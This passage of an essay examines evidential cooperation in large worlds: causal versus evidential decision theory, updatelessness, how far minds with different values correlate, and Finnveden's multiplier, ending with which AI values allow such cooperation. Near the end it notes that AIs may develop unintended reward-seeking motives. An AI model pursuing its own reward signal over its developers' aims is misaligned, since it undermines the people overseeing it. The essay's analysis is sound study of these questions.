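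Kollin therefore prefers a version of the theory that uses conditional probabilities. Both functions approximate the same ideal, so learning the output of one is evidence about the output of the other, and this may be enough for cooperation. He compares the standard version to a CDT agent who thinks that a perfect physical copy of her is literally her. She would cooperate with the copy, but would stop if someone painted one of their rooms a slightly different color, since the copy would no longer be perfect.

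Kollin considers whether both agents might compute the ideal answer exactly for easy problems and use approximations only for hard ones, but they would then have to draw the line between easy and hard in exactly the same place. Alternatively, each agent could aim at whatever ideal FDT would recommend and treat everyone else's approximation as partly a product of that ideal, which would give it partial influence over the others. Kollin finds this plausible at first sight but isn't sure the influence would be real. If it isn't, the agents are only pretending to influence each other, and it's unclear why they shouldn't defect.

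His argument relies on a very strict standard of sameness. The 2020 evolutionary model of FDT used a looser one, assuming an 80% correlation between two players. A looser standard might count two procedures as the same if they match in the steps that determine the choice. Distant civilizations would then qualify again, but someone would have to specify those steps. The evidential version also has trouble if AIs start from different basic principles and then improve themselves. Kollin grants that their correlation might be too weak for cooperation under either version.

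### Would a causal AI rewrite itself?

An AI's first decision theory might not matter much, because a clever CDT agent might notice that CDT loses money in games with copies and change its own program. This argument has some merit. In one of Oesterheld's thought experiments, a perfectly reliable predictor tells a player that it will copy her atom by atom tonight. Tomorrow she will play the donation game against the copies, for a thousand times the usual money. She also gets a book on self-hypnosis that would let her commit to any action.

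If she follows CDT and does nothing, all twenty players will defect tomorrow and get $5,000 each. If she hypnotizes herself today, the copies will inherit the commitment, so her act *causes* nineteen other people to cooperate, and each player gets $38,000. A CDT agent who expects many such situations could adopt a general rule at some time *t* instead of making separate commitments: in any later situation, do what I would have committed myself to at *t*.

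The rule covers only copies and scans made after *t*. If the predictor had made the copies the night before, hypnosis would come too late to affect them, so a CDT agent would see no point in it. A's AI likewise cannot affect a distant civilization's AI by changing itself. Any resemblance between the two would come from evolution and engineering independently producing similar reasoning in both places. The rewritten agent would therefore cooperate with copies made after *t* and satisfy a predictor who scanned it after *t*, but it would still keep its 100 units instead of giving them to B.

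Oesterheld allows a partial exception if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. Branches that split off after the rewrite contain descendants of the rewritten agent, so the commitment covers them. He also notes that a CDT agent might leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem if it suspects that it is the predictor's simulation and cares about the real agent's money, because the simulated choice causes the prediction. Similarly, a distant civilization that simulated A's AI could give that AI a causal reason to cooperate, but this is closer to acausal trade than to ECL.

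An EDT agent's initial beliefs about correlation also affect which successors it would create. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which a player can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each can pick a program that always defects or an updateless EDT program. Two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike, so each would cooperate. But Alice thinks that her choice of program is no evidence about Bob's, and that he is 50% likely to pick the updateless one. She therefore expects to receive $5 from Bob's program whichever one she picks. The updateless program would only cost her $1, so she picks the one that defects.

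Finnveden suspects that, in general, an EDT agent would want its successor to help those with whom the agent was correlated at the handover, and to ignore any new correlations the successor acquires. If he is right, the moment when an AI first becomes able to rewrite itself matters a great deal. An AI that follows CDT at that moment would rule out cooperation with distant civilizations, while an EDT agent would continue to cooperate with those it was correlated with by then.

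### How learning destroys influence

An EDT agent's choice gives it no new evidence about something it is already certain of. If A's AI is certain that B's AI helps, then *p* and *q* are both 1, the gap between them is zero, and A's AI should keep its resources. It should do the same if it is certain that B's AI doesn't help. The postal worker's forecast prevented cooperation in the donation game for the same reason.

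Facts about the agent's own situation can also undermine cooperation, even when they contain no information about what others choose. In Oesterheld's example, two agents whose reasoning correlates perfectly know that tomorrow each will get two buttons for a remote-controlled cake maker. Each agent can press only one button. The first sends cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the other agent. The machine makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, and the agents don't yet know which. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry.

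Suppose that the flavors are equally likely, that a button sends one slice home or 1.2 slices to the other agent, and that a slice is worth 2 to an agent who prefers its flavor and 1 to the other. Agent 1's prospects are then as follows:

| Policy that both agents follow | Strawberry machine | Vanilla machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send cake to oneself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Send cake to the other agent | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
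| Send all cake to whoever prefers the flavor | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Today both agents like the last policy best. Tomorrow they learn that the machine makes vanilla. Under that policy, agent 1 must send away 1.2 slices and get nothing, although it could have a slice by ignoring the deal. An ordinary EDT agent then drops the policy. The agents might still settle on sending cake to each other, but both have lost something by the previous day's standards.

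For an AI, the equivalent of the vanilla machine might be learning that its civilization is unusually strong, or that few others share its values. Finnveden describes two agents who each have a 50% chance of gaining power later. Both can benefit from a deal in which whoever gains power also serves the other's values, but only if they commit before they learn who won.

Plenty of information is harmless, though, and some is worth using resources to get. Finnveden works out which under a "no prediction" assumption, which says that nothing one agent observes, apart from its own choice and the effects of that choice, is correlated with what the other does. This excludes acausal trade based on prediction. Evidence that meets this condition may raise or lower an agent's estimate of its influence, but on average it does not change the estimate.

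In his symmetrical case, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. They are unsure how much their choices correlate, and a cheap test would tell them. If the result is good, paying raises the chance of receiving $3 by 50 percentage points, which is worth $1.50 and so justifies the $1. If the result is bad, the increase is only 10 points, which is worth 30 cents. If they think a good result is 80% likely, paying without the test gains each of them 26 cents on average. Testing first and paying only after a good result gains them 40 cents on average, minus the price of the test. An EDT agent therefore buys the test if it costs less than 14 cents, as common sense would suggest.

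His results are much odder when evidence runs in only one direction. Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice is evidence only about Bob's, Bob's only about Carol's, and Carol's only about Alice's. If Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which doesn't help Alice. If she sends it to Carol, whose choice is evidence about her own, that is evidence that Bob will likewise send money to Alice, whose choice is evidence about his. Each should therefore send money to the person whose choice is evidence about their own.

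Now suppose that each of the three has a 50% chance of having complete influence over the next person and otherwise has none, and that a 10-cent test can reveal whether any one of them has it. If Alice pays Carol without testing, she gains 50 cents on average. If she tests whether she influences Bob and pays only when she does, Bob will probably adopt a similar policy, and her average gain falls to 15 cents. If she instead tests whether Carol influences her and pays only when Carol does, it rises to 90 cents. Finnveden calls the conclusion "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him.

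How far this applies to an advanced AI depends on the "no prediction" assumption, which looks fragile in that case. An AI that simulated other histories to find out what distant civilizations value might also find out whether they cooperate, and it would then learn little about their cooperation from its own choice. Oesterheld similarly warns that researching whether others cooperate, or whether the compromise benefits oneself, can do harm if the researcher hasn't committed herself beforehand.

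### What updatelessness repairs, and how far back it goes

An updateless agent 1 sends its 1.2 slices of vanilla away without regret, because that was the best policy before it knew the flavor.

Oesterheld argues for becoming updateless by showing the value of commitment in a case known as counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor will toss a coin and ask for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid the $100 on tails. Committing to pay is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. Anyone who expects more cases like this should therefore commit in advance to all such policies at once, which amounts to becoming updateless.

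But the commitment argument covers only what an agent learns after it commits, so Oesterheld suggests that people become updateless before they encounter information that would change the terms of the compromise. He mentions other justifications that might also cover what an agent already knows, but considers them less obvious and not well established.

Updatelessness does not specify how far back an AI should go when it asks which policy was best. Suppose A's AI learns that its civilization is far stronger than most before it starts to think about ECL. If it judges policies from the moment it became updateless, it already knew then that weak civilizations have little to offer, and it may exclude them. If it goes back to a point before it knew its civilization's strength, it has to allow for being one of the weak and will probably want the strong to help them. If it goes back even further,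 it wouldn't know its own values either, and would have no reason to favor them.

The agent also needs a prior, the set of probabilities it held before it learned anything. Agent 1 might have begun with 90% confidence in a strawberry machine, in which case the deal looked very good and the vanilla is a large, unexpected loss. Finnveden points out that agents with different priors can often find bets on correlation that both of them like, and that the one with the wrong beliefs will tend to lose. An updateless agent keeps honoring a bad bet even after the evidence turns against it, when an ordinary agent could drop it.

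It isn't clear that an EDT agent would choose to become fully updateless. Oesterheld expects agents who reject CDT to commit themselves to updatelessness about everything they learn in future. But when Alice chose a program, she rejected the updateless one. The two views agree about the cake maker, where the agents are already correlated on the first day, but differ when only the agents' successors are correlated.

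Oesterheld doubts that this would change the terms of ECL much. An agent would have to learn a great deal about the rest of the multiverse before it could tell that the compromise was bad for it, since a loss in its own part may come with gains elsewhere. This is more reassuring about humans than about a system that could learn that much.

### The case for keeping the resources

Causal decision theorists argue from dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that, in the ordinary game, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The argument is if anything stronger when applied to ECL. Even an EDT agent has to agree that, whatever it later learned about B, it would wish it had kept its 100 units. The sacrifice is certain and falls on people at home, who get in return only good news about a place they will never see. A causalist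 can also question whether to trust a theory on which a rational agent may need to avoid learning a true forecast.

Causalists add that reasoning from correlation can recommend plainly bad choices. In Yudkowsky's version of the chewing-gum case, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. But gum protects people whether or not they have a gene that causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone should therefore chew gum, but someone who reasoned from the overall correlation would avoid it.

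Oesterheld gives two answers. First, the correlation in ECL comes from two agents reasoning alike, while the gene acts on people's choices from outside. Second, even an EDT agent may chew gum if the gene works by making people *want* it. An agent who already knows how much she wants gum, and decides by studying the statistics, learns nothing more about her genes from her decision. Similarly, wet grass is no sign of rain to someone who knows that the sprinkler was on.

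The second answer seems to me to handle the gum case well, but neither answers the main argument, because a causalist can accept both and still point out that helping B does nothing for A. The remaining disagreement is over whether an agent should ask what difference its act makes or how well it can expect things to go if it acts that way. The hypnosis example is somewhat awkward for causalists, since a CDT agent will pay in the evening to make itself cooperate and then regret the next morning that it can't defect. But they can consistently reply that the commitment has an effect in the evening and no longer does in the morning.

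### Betting on the theory with more at stake

MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruistic agent unsure which of these positions is right should usually act as EDT recommends, even if it thinks CDT is much more likely to be true.

One version of Newcomb's problem replaces the $1,000 with a single dose of a cure for a fatal disease and the $1 million with ten doses. The predictor is right 99% of the time. On causal decision theory (CDT), taking both boxes saves one more life. On evidential decision theory (EDT), taking only the opaque box saves 8.8 more lives on average. Someone with 99% confidence in CDT and 1% in EDT, who weights each theory's stakes by her confidence in it, would take both boxes.

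But other people across time and space probably face similar choices, and an altruist cares about the lives they save too. On CDT, they are irrelevant to her decision because she can't affect them. On EDT, each one whose choice correlates with hers raises the stakes. If her taking one box is evidence that each of them is 1 percentage point more likely to do the same, then 1,025 such people are enough to make taking one box the better choice. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate by Bostrom that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

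An agent may have reason to hedge between decision theories instead of following only the one she finds most convincing. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the first box is empty and the second may hold $1 million. According to CDT, it makes no difference whether she takes both boxes or only the second, but according to EDT, taking both is much worse. It seems obvious that even a committed causalist with slight doubts should take only the second box. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake according to EDT. However, an agent who is unsure about decision theories should presumably also be unsure about the rules for hedging between them, then about the rules for choosing those rules, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume that it has a solution.

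Comparing the stakes is another difficulty. When people are torn between two moral theories, there may be no common unit for measuring what is at stake under each. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are an easier case. CDT and EDT differ in the probabilities they use, so an agent can use the same values for both, such as lives saved.

The method does not favor EDT by definition, though a critic might think so because a theory that counts effects on billions of strangers will nearly always have more at stake. In the paper's counterexample, an evil twin makes the same choice as the agent and gives half as much money to a cause that undoes her charity's work. The twin halves the stakes on EDT, to $4,800, and leaves them at $10,000 on CDT. But according to the paper, such cases should be rare in a world with very many agents, so in practice EDT will nearly always win.

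The wager raises a worry about fanaticism, which *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines as preferring a tiny probability of enormous value to a guarantee of a modest amount. In an infinite universe, on the method MacAskill and colleagues use to compare infinite outcomes, any confidence in EDT above zero is enough for the wager to work, even one in a trillion. One problem with this method is that it can rank two outcomes differently just because the same people live in different places. An agent that reasons like this could end up following whichever theory implies that its actions have the most influence, however implausible the theory is.

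Wilkinson defends fanaticism by arguing that avoiding it is worse. Someone who rejects it must, among other things, let her rankings depend on remote events she can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. But the finite version of the wager doesn't need his defense. A one percent credence in EDT is not tiny, and a lower one would be hard to justify when about a fifth of philosophers would take one box. If EDT is true and an agent has a small chance of influencing each of many others, she is nearly certain to influence some of them, as Oesterheld points out, provided the chances are mostly independent. The gamble is on EDT itself, because if CDT is true the agent has no such influence on anyone.

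For an AI, the wager works only if the AI has universe-wide values, and even then it supports following EDT, which may or may not recommend cooperation. Suppose a million distant AIs share the values of A's AI, a million others have B's values, and each can either keep 100 units for its own values or give 300 to the other's. If a decision by A's AI to help makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to help, A's values lose 1 million units from the AIs that share them and gain 3 million from the others, which far outweighs the 100 units given up at home. But if the AIs with B's values become only 0.1 percentage points more likely to help, the gain falls to 300,000 units while the loss stays at 1 million. EDT then recommends against helping, even though the stakes are still far larger than the 100 units at home.

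## Do minds with different values decide alike, and how much depends on it?

In the example with a million AIs on each side, whether A gains from helping depends on two quantities. The first, *b*, is how much a decision by A's AI to help raises the chance that an AI with B's values helps. The second, *a*, is how much it raises that chance for an AI that shares A's values. Each AI that helps gives up 100 units and the other side gains 300, so A gains from helping only if *b* is more than a third of *a*.

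A larger universe doesn't change this. Oesterheld points out that if someone's cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10 million more cooperators. But she still loses when the agents who share her values cooperate, and having ten times as many agents multiplies both her gains and her losses by ten. So neither weak correlations nor huge numbers of agents affect the case for ECL unless they change the ratio *b*/*a*.

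Exact copies are the extreme case. If an agent influences both her copies and agents with other values, her copies count against helping those other agents, because they make the same sacrifice at the expense of the same goals. If she influences only her copies, *b* is zero and she should act as she would have anyway. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of answers to common objections, says that influence over copies has no bearing on what to do because they share the agent's values, which is correct only when she influences nobody else.

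### One encounter, and then very many

Suppose that humans meet an alien civilization once, briefly, and will never meet it again. Each side can give up 1 unit so that the other gains 3, and neither learns the other's choice beforehand. A human who has to decide for her side might help because she cares about the aliens, or because her choice is evidence about theirs. (The aliens might also predict her choice and respond to the prediction, but that is closer to acausal trade.)

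Let *K* be how much she values a unit for the aliens compared with a unit for humans, and let *C* be how much her helping raises the probability that the aliens help. She should help if *K* + *C* is more than a third, ignoring a small term in which the two are multiplied. *C* alone is unlikely to exceed a third. She has already seen how people behave in many other dilemmas, so she learns little new from her own choice, even though the two sides face the same problem and may reason about it in somewhat similar ways.

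The calculation changes if such encounters happen all over a vast universe. Her choice is then weak evidence about an enormous number of other encounters, and her own hardly counts in the total. For every additional player who helps, some stranger gains 3 and the helper loses 1. The strangers are a random sample of all players, while the helpers are disproportionately players whose decisions correlate with hers. She should therefore help if

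3 × (how much she cares about the average player) > how much she cares about the average player who correlates with her.

The average on the right gives more weight to players with a stronger correlation. The overall strength of the correlations no longer appears, so it doesn't matter that *C* is tiny.

Someone who cares only about her own future and that of people almost identical to her fails this test badly, because the people she cares about are the ones who decide as she does. Someone with impartial values might pass it easily. Many people are somewhere in between, and for them it matters whether anything shapes both their values and their decisions. For example, if a taste for abstract argument tends to make people both utilitarians and cooperators, then a utilitarian's choice to cooperate is evidence mostly about other utilitarians.

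### Cooperative sadists

Oesterheld's case for correlation across values begins with an objection from moral philosophy. Moral realists believe there are moral facts, and some of them think any rational agent who looked into morality would come to accept them. If using the right decision theory is part of being rational, perhaps all the agents who use it end up with the same values and have nothing to trade.

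He replies that several decision theories support superrational cooperation, so cooperators don't all need to have found the correct one. He also sees no sign of convergence in values. Yudkowsky and the essayist Brian Tomasik, for example, agree that decision theory has to take non-causal considerations into account, but they have very different values.

Oesterheld mainly argues that decision theories are about how to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. He imagines twenty pure sadists playing the donation game, where the payoff is hours of torturing someone instead of dollars. If their choices correlate strongly enough, each sadist should cooperate, because this gets all of them more hours. Morally, they ought to defect, but a decision theory that led them to defect would be useless to them. Oesterheld concludes that agents with all sorts of values will adopt a decision theory similar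 to ours, and that their decisions will therefore correlate with ours.

The example shows that an EDT agent can be a sadist, but not how many are. Oesterheld accepts that values and decision procedures may be correlated in practice, though he thinks it very unlikely that the correlation is strong enough to make ECL much less relevant. Agents that share a decision theory may also decide differently, because EDT requires conditional probabilities but doesn't specify what they are. Oesterheld mentions this when he argues against the idea that people correlate only with their near-copies. He says that EDT is compatible with many ways of assigning these probabilities, so a huge variety of minds can follow it. But the more varied these minds are, the less one of them can learn about the others from its own choice.

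Humans provide some evidence that minds with different values can reason alike. Finnveden's draft *Implications of ECL* considers two groups of people who give great weight to the far future: those who mainly want it to contain a lot of good and those who mainly want to prevent terrible suffering. Members of both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways. However, they live on the same planet and learned about ECL from the same few writers, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds that have neither in common with them.

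Oesterheld finds it implausible that the correlation is negative, which would make helping evidence that others *don't* help. Someone who thinks that one in a thousand evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and then hears that a randomly chosen one does, would hardly lower her estimate. He also shows that if cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the average covariance between pairs of *n* agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is about −0.00000025 for a million agents.

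This limit is only partly reassuring, because it applies to the average over all pairs. If two equally large camps with different values always do the opposite of each other, the average covariance is exactly at the lower limit, even though members of different camps are perfectly negatively correlated. A member who helped the other camp would learn that her own camp was giving everything away and getting nothing back. It's hard to think of a mechanism that would produce this on a large scale, although Gloor's Straightforwardists and Complicatedists drift apart in a slightly similar way. A correlation close to zero is a more realistic worry.

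### Common ancestry

DiGiovanni expects agents to correlate much more with those who share their values. He doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide those of advanced superintelligences either. He later wrote that his essay "basically holds up", although he didn't consider it that important compared with other topics.

Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, makes a similar case step by step, though he says DiGiovanni makes it better. He imagines Alice, who has devoted her career to preventing suffering on an astronomical scale and then hears about ECL. Buhler thinks her decision correlates with someone else's only if the two have compatible non-causal decision theories, similar ways of turning evidence into beliefs, and compatible starting evidence.

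Buhler considers this combination extremely demanding. Alice might react differently to the same argument depending on her mood, or on the voice and social status of whoever presents it, so even two versions of Alice on different days might not correlate. If another agent does meet all the conditions, the two most likely have a similar origin, which would tend to give them similar values as well. Buhler compares this to biology. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a recent common ancestor. Unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features, but such close resemblance is much rarer.

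Alice may still correlate with some agents who have different values. But those agents would have had to reach her way of deciding by one of a few narrow paths, so there's no reason to expect their values to be typical of superrational agents. Buhler thinks she could learn their values only by running simulations accurate enough to capture the effects of tiny accidents, which would use more resources than she could hope to gain. Without such simulations, she is more likely to be a "sucker" who makes sacrifices for the wrong agents. He therefore recommends assuming that ECL changes nothing in practice until someone shows otherwise. He adds that he probably argued for this more strongly than he believed it.

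Part of this argument doesn't affect the ratio. Alice's moods weaken her correlation with tomorrow's Alice, who shares her values, as well as with strangers. For simplicity, Buhler treats correlation as something two agents either have or lack. If it comes in degrees, the fragility of human reasoning could reduce *a* and *b* in the same proportion and leave *b*/*a* unchanged.

The point about common origins is much more damaging, because a shared history would raise *a* more than *b*. How much more depends on how Alice reaches her decision. If she follows a few abstract steps that any careful reasoner would find, her history may matter as little as a schoolchild's does when dividing 507 by 13. If she relies on a gut feeling about which strange arguments to trust, it could matter a great deal. Hofstadter's friends read the same letter and disagreed about it, which suggests that gut feelings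 play a large part, at least in humans.

### A choice that everyone might face

One way to defend ECL is to look for a decision so abstract that it is the same for everyone. One proposal, from the comments on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, is to commit to doing one's best, from now on, for the combined values of all the agents one cooperates with. The idea is that this option occurs naturally to many kinds of agents, that they can really commit to it, and that they are in reasonably similar positions when they consider it. A sadist and a utilitarian would then be making the same choice, even though they would act very differently without it.

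One commenter was not convinced by this claim, but called it a "huge crux" and wondered why advocates of ECL hadn't emphasized it more. The claim about similar positions looks like the weakest part. An agent who knows that her values are rare, or that strangers could do little to promote them, has less to gain from the commitment than an agent with popular values. If she takes this into account, her choice is evidence mainly about others in equally bad positions. An updateless agent could ignore what she knows about her position, but only if she decides as she would have before learning it.

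Another commenter raised the concern that reasoning about ECL may break the correlation it relies on. Suppose that Alice and a stranger have always thought alike, but Alice has now started to reason about ECL and the stranger hasn't. Their decisions may no longer correlate. For ECL to work, her decision has to correlate with the stranger's *after* she has taken the correlation into account.

Finnveden's draft gives an argument on each side. The case for ECL is almost the same whatever a person values, so there is no obvious reason for her response to depend on her values. But most of her evidence about how people in general respond to such arguments comes from observing other people. Her own decision might add information mainly about agents who are especially like her, and sharing her values could be an important part of being like her. A slight influence over the far larger group of roughly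 similar agents adds up to more than her influence over exact duplicates, so the question is whether values help to define that larger group.

Finnveden is quite uncertain, but he feels that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do. He was thinking of humans with different priorities for the far future, and it would be surprising if the figure were higher for aliens. In the example with a million AIs on each side, *b*/*a* has to exceed a third for A's AI to help, so at exactly 10% it should keep its resources. If a unit were worth more than 10 to the other side instead of 3, it should help.

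### Correlations that nobody can check

There may be no right or wrong answer about these correlations. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who stresses that EDT relies on an agent's own conditional degrees of belief, which are different from statistical frequencies. When A's AI estimates that B's AI is 70% likely to help if A's does and 30% likely otherwise, both percentages are A's AI's own degrees of belief.

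Experience can correct at most one of these beliefs. If A's AI keeps its resources, no later event can show whether it was right about what B's AI would have done if A's had helped. Calculation may not settle the question either. A's AI is a program that will produce one particular output in a given situation, so asking what B's program would do if A's produced the other output is a bit like asking what else would be true if 91 were prime. An AI needs some way of thinking about such questions before it knows its own output, but two AIs that agree about every fact they can check could still think about these questions differently.

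Suppose that B's AI believes that helping would raise the chance of help in return by only 10 percentage points. In the game with 100 units on each side, A's AI helps because its estimate of 40 points is above the one-third threshold, while B's AI keeps its resources. A ends up with nothing and B with 400. A's AI was unlucky by its own estimate, but it had allowed a 30% chance of this, so the result doesn't refute that estimate. If each AI had been slightly more pessimistic, neither would have helped, and each civilization would have missed out on the 200 units it could have gained from mutual help, without ever finding out.

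AIs that can observe each other could learn from repeated failures of this kind. If they regularly miss out on gains from cooperation, they have an incentive to adopt compatible ways of judging correlations, and an AI could occasionally cooperate at random to see what happens. Civilizations that can't observe each other can't use either remedy, because they don't learn how their choices turned out. They would have to develop compatible ways of judging correlations in dealings at home and then apply them to each other.

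Buhler assumes that correlation is an objective fact, which he acknowledges is somewhat controversial, and says his conclusions would hold even if it weren't. He seems to dismiss that possibility too quickly. If there is no fact of the matter, evidence could not show that an agent who puts *b*/*a* at a third is mistaken, or that one who puts it at a hundredth is. But the agent with the higher estimate still has to ask whose decisions hers are evidence about, and the natural candidates are agents whose untested hunches resemble her own. If hunches and values both come from an agent's history, the problem of common ancestry returns.

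### What a wager can do

*Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein, 2018) gives three arguments for acting as if ECL has practical implications. According to each, as with the wager on EDT, an agent should focus on the possibility in which her choice matters most. One argument supports acting as if one's decisions correlate with those of many agents who are not exact copies.

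Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* refers to this post in connection with the ratio *b*/*a*. A reader objected in the comments that the post doesn't bear on it. As Treutlein noted, agents who are not exact copies may still largely share one's values. In that case, following the wager wouldn't change what one does.

The objection is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that Alice is 99% confident she influences only a thousand near-copies and sees a 1% chance that she influences a billion agents just as strongly. The second possibility adds 10 million agents to her expected influence and the first adds only 990, so she should act as if she influences the billion. But if the billion all share her values, *b* is still zero.

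Suppose instead that she makes the wager about values directly. She is certain that she influences a million agents who share her values, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that she also influences a million who don't. She influences the first million in either case, so the wager does not amplify her 1%, and her expected influence over the others is only a hundredth as large.

A wager on broad influence can favor cooperation if that influence would extend both to agents who share one's values and to agents who don't. If Alice gives a 1% chance to influencing a billion agents of each kind, and otherwise influences only the million who share her values, the expected number of agents she influences who have different values is about 0.91 times the expected number who share hers. But she should also consider that she might influence a billion agents who share her values and nobody else. If she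 gives that a 10% chance, the ratio falls to about 0.09. The result depends on which of the two high-influence possibilities is more likely, and Oesterheld and DiGiovanni disagree about this.

As Buhler mentions, the gains from trade may be large even if only a very small share of Alice's correlates have different values, as long as the total number of correlates is enormous. But the losses grow at the same rate, so Alice should still do only those favors that sacrifice very little of what she values compared with how much they benefit others.

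### Finnveden's multiplier

Finnveden expresses the dispute as a formula for how much ECL should increase a person's interest in work that benefits distant civilizations of all kinds, such as making AIs more cooperative toward them, compared with work that mainly serves that person's own values.

His model has *N* civilizations. For each civilization *i*, *v*(*i*) is the overlap between its values and hers, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (she cares about benefits to its values as much as benefits to her own). Her influence *c*(*i*) is the probability that the civilization's decision is linked to hers, in which case it takes the analogous action. Otherwise, it acts independently. She can benefit either her own values by *x* units or those of a randomly chosen civilization by 1 unit.

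Let *f* be the average of *v*(*i*) over all civilizations. Without ECL, the two options are worth *x* and *f* to her, so she should benefit the random civilization if *f* is greater than *x*. With ECL, she also has to count what the other civilizations do:

- If she serves her own values, each civilization is more likely by *c*(*i*) to serve its own, which is worth *x* × *v*(*i*) to her. The total is *x* × Σ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*).
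- If she benefits a random civilization, each civilization is more likely by *c*(*i*) to do likewise, which is worth *f* to her on average. The total is *f* × Σ *c*(*i*).

She should now benefit the random civilization if *x* is less than *f* × Σ *c*(*i*) / Σ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*). ECL has therefore multiplied the worth of doing so by

*M* = Σ *c*(*i*) / Σ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*).

This is the rule from the alien encounters in another form, since it compares the civilizations that correlate with her to the ones that both correlate with her and share her values. To bring in *a* and *b*, Finnveden defines them as weighted averages of her influence:

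*a* = Σ *c*(*i*)*v*(*i*) / Σ *v*(*i*)

*b* = Σ *c*(*i*)(1 − *v*(*i*)) / Σ (1 − *v*(*i*))

The overlaps add up to *Nf*, and the amounts by which they fall short of 1 add up to *N*(1 − *f*). Her total influence is therefore *aNf* + *bN*(1 − *f*), and the part weighted by shared values is *aNf*. Dividing one by the other gives

*M* = 1 + (*b*/*a*) × (1 − *f*)/*f*.

*N* cancels out, and multiplying every *c*(*i*) by the same number changes nothing.

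To estimate *f*, Finnveden gives a one-third chance to ending up with fairly simple values, such as a form of hedonistic utilitarianism, which he supposes would appeal to a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values. Otherwise, he expects to have complex values and to care about benefits to other civilizations 10% as much as benefits to his own. Together, these guesses give an *f* of about 0.18. He feels "pretty clueless" about *b*/*a* and picks one third, which makes *M* about 2.5. Other values of *f* and *b*/*a* give quite different results:

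| *b*/*a* | *f* = 0.05 | *f* = 0.18 | *f* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5.6 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

With Finnveden's *f*, ECL makes benefits to a random civilization 5.6 times as important if values make no difference to correlation (*b*/*a* = 1). If *b*/*a* is 0.01, which would fit a view like DiGiovanni's, ECL makes them only 5% more important. Finnveden calls his inputs "terrible" and suspects that with much more thought he would arrive at a multiplier between 1.5 and 10. With his *f*, a multiplier of 1.5 corresponds to a *b*/*a* of about 0.11, close to the 10% in his draft. A multiplier of 10 requires a smaller *f*, which would have to be at most 0.1 if *b*/*a* is 1 and below 0.04 if *b*/*a* is a third.

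A high multiplier doesn't necessarily mean much concern for others, because it may only reflect how little concern there was to begin with. Multiplying *M* by *f* gives the weight that a benefit to a random civilization ends up with, compared with the same benefit to one's own values:

*f* + (*b*/*a*)(1 − *f*).

With Finnveden's guesses, this is about 0.45. For someone with an *f* of 0.001 and the same ratio, the multiplier is 334, but the weight is only about 0.33. As Finnveden notes, caring about others' values for their own sake and caring about them because of ECL roughly add together, so ECL makes the greatest proportional difference to people who otherwise care very little about those values.

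Finnveden's model assumes that other civilizations face a comparable choice, with a similar value of *x*, though he considers this assumption a bit shaky. If humans could help strangers with unusually little sacrifice, they couldn't expect strangers to be able to help them with equally little. He leaves out civilizations with purely local values because they have no reason to take part in ECL and so don't correlate with him in the relevant way. For this estimate, he also assumes no relevant correlation with misaligned AIs.

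Finnveden's two guesses are also less independent than they seem. Suppose that every civilization's values overlap with one's own by exactly 10%. No group then shares one's values more than any other, so *b* must equal *a*, and the multiplier is 10 however the correlations are distributed. *b*/*a* can fall below 1 only if some civilizations are closer to one's own than others, both in what they value and in how they decide. A guess about *b*/*a* is therefore partly a guess about how many civilizations are close in both ways, and his 10% for complex values could mean either a few close matches or a slight resemblance to everyone.

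## Which values and beliefs would make an AI able and willing to cooperate?

Finnveden left civilizations with purely local values out of his formula because they have no reason to take part in ECL. An AI may likewise have no reason to take part, even if it follows EDT and reasons much like AIs elsewhere. Oesterheld lists five conditions that must hold for an agent to gain from cooperating. It must care about the state of the world, not only about its own actions or mental states. Its concern must extend to places where other cooperators might live. Others must be able to work out what it wants, and they must have the means to provide it. Finally, the exchange must leave everyone better off than if no one had cooperated.

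These are conditions for benefiting from help. For ECL to change what an AI does, the AI must also be able to work out someone else's values and serve them.

### Rewards, tasks and rules

An AI that cares only about its own reward signal, the score that its training process gives it, has nothing to gain from strangers, because that score is a number in a computer on its own planet. If A's AI is like this and spends its 100 units on B, that may be excellent evidence that B's AI will be generous too, but nothing B's AI does can change the number. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that AIs may well develop unintended motives that take few resources to satisfy, and names reward-seeking as the most notable candidate. A developer who controls the computer could easily satisfy this motive, but a distant civilization couldn't. An AI that wanted high scores to exist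 anywhere, in any machine, could gain from strangers, because they could build such machines.

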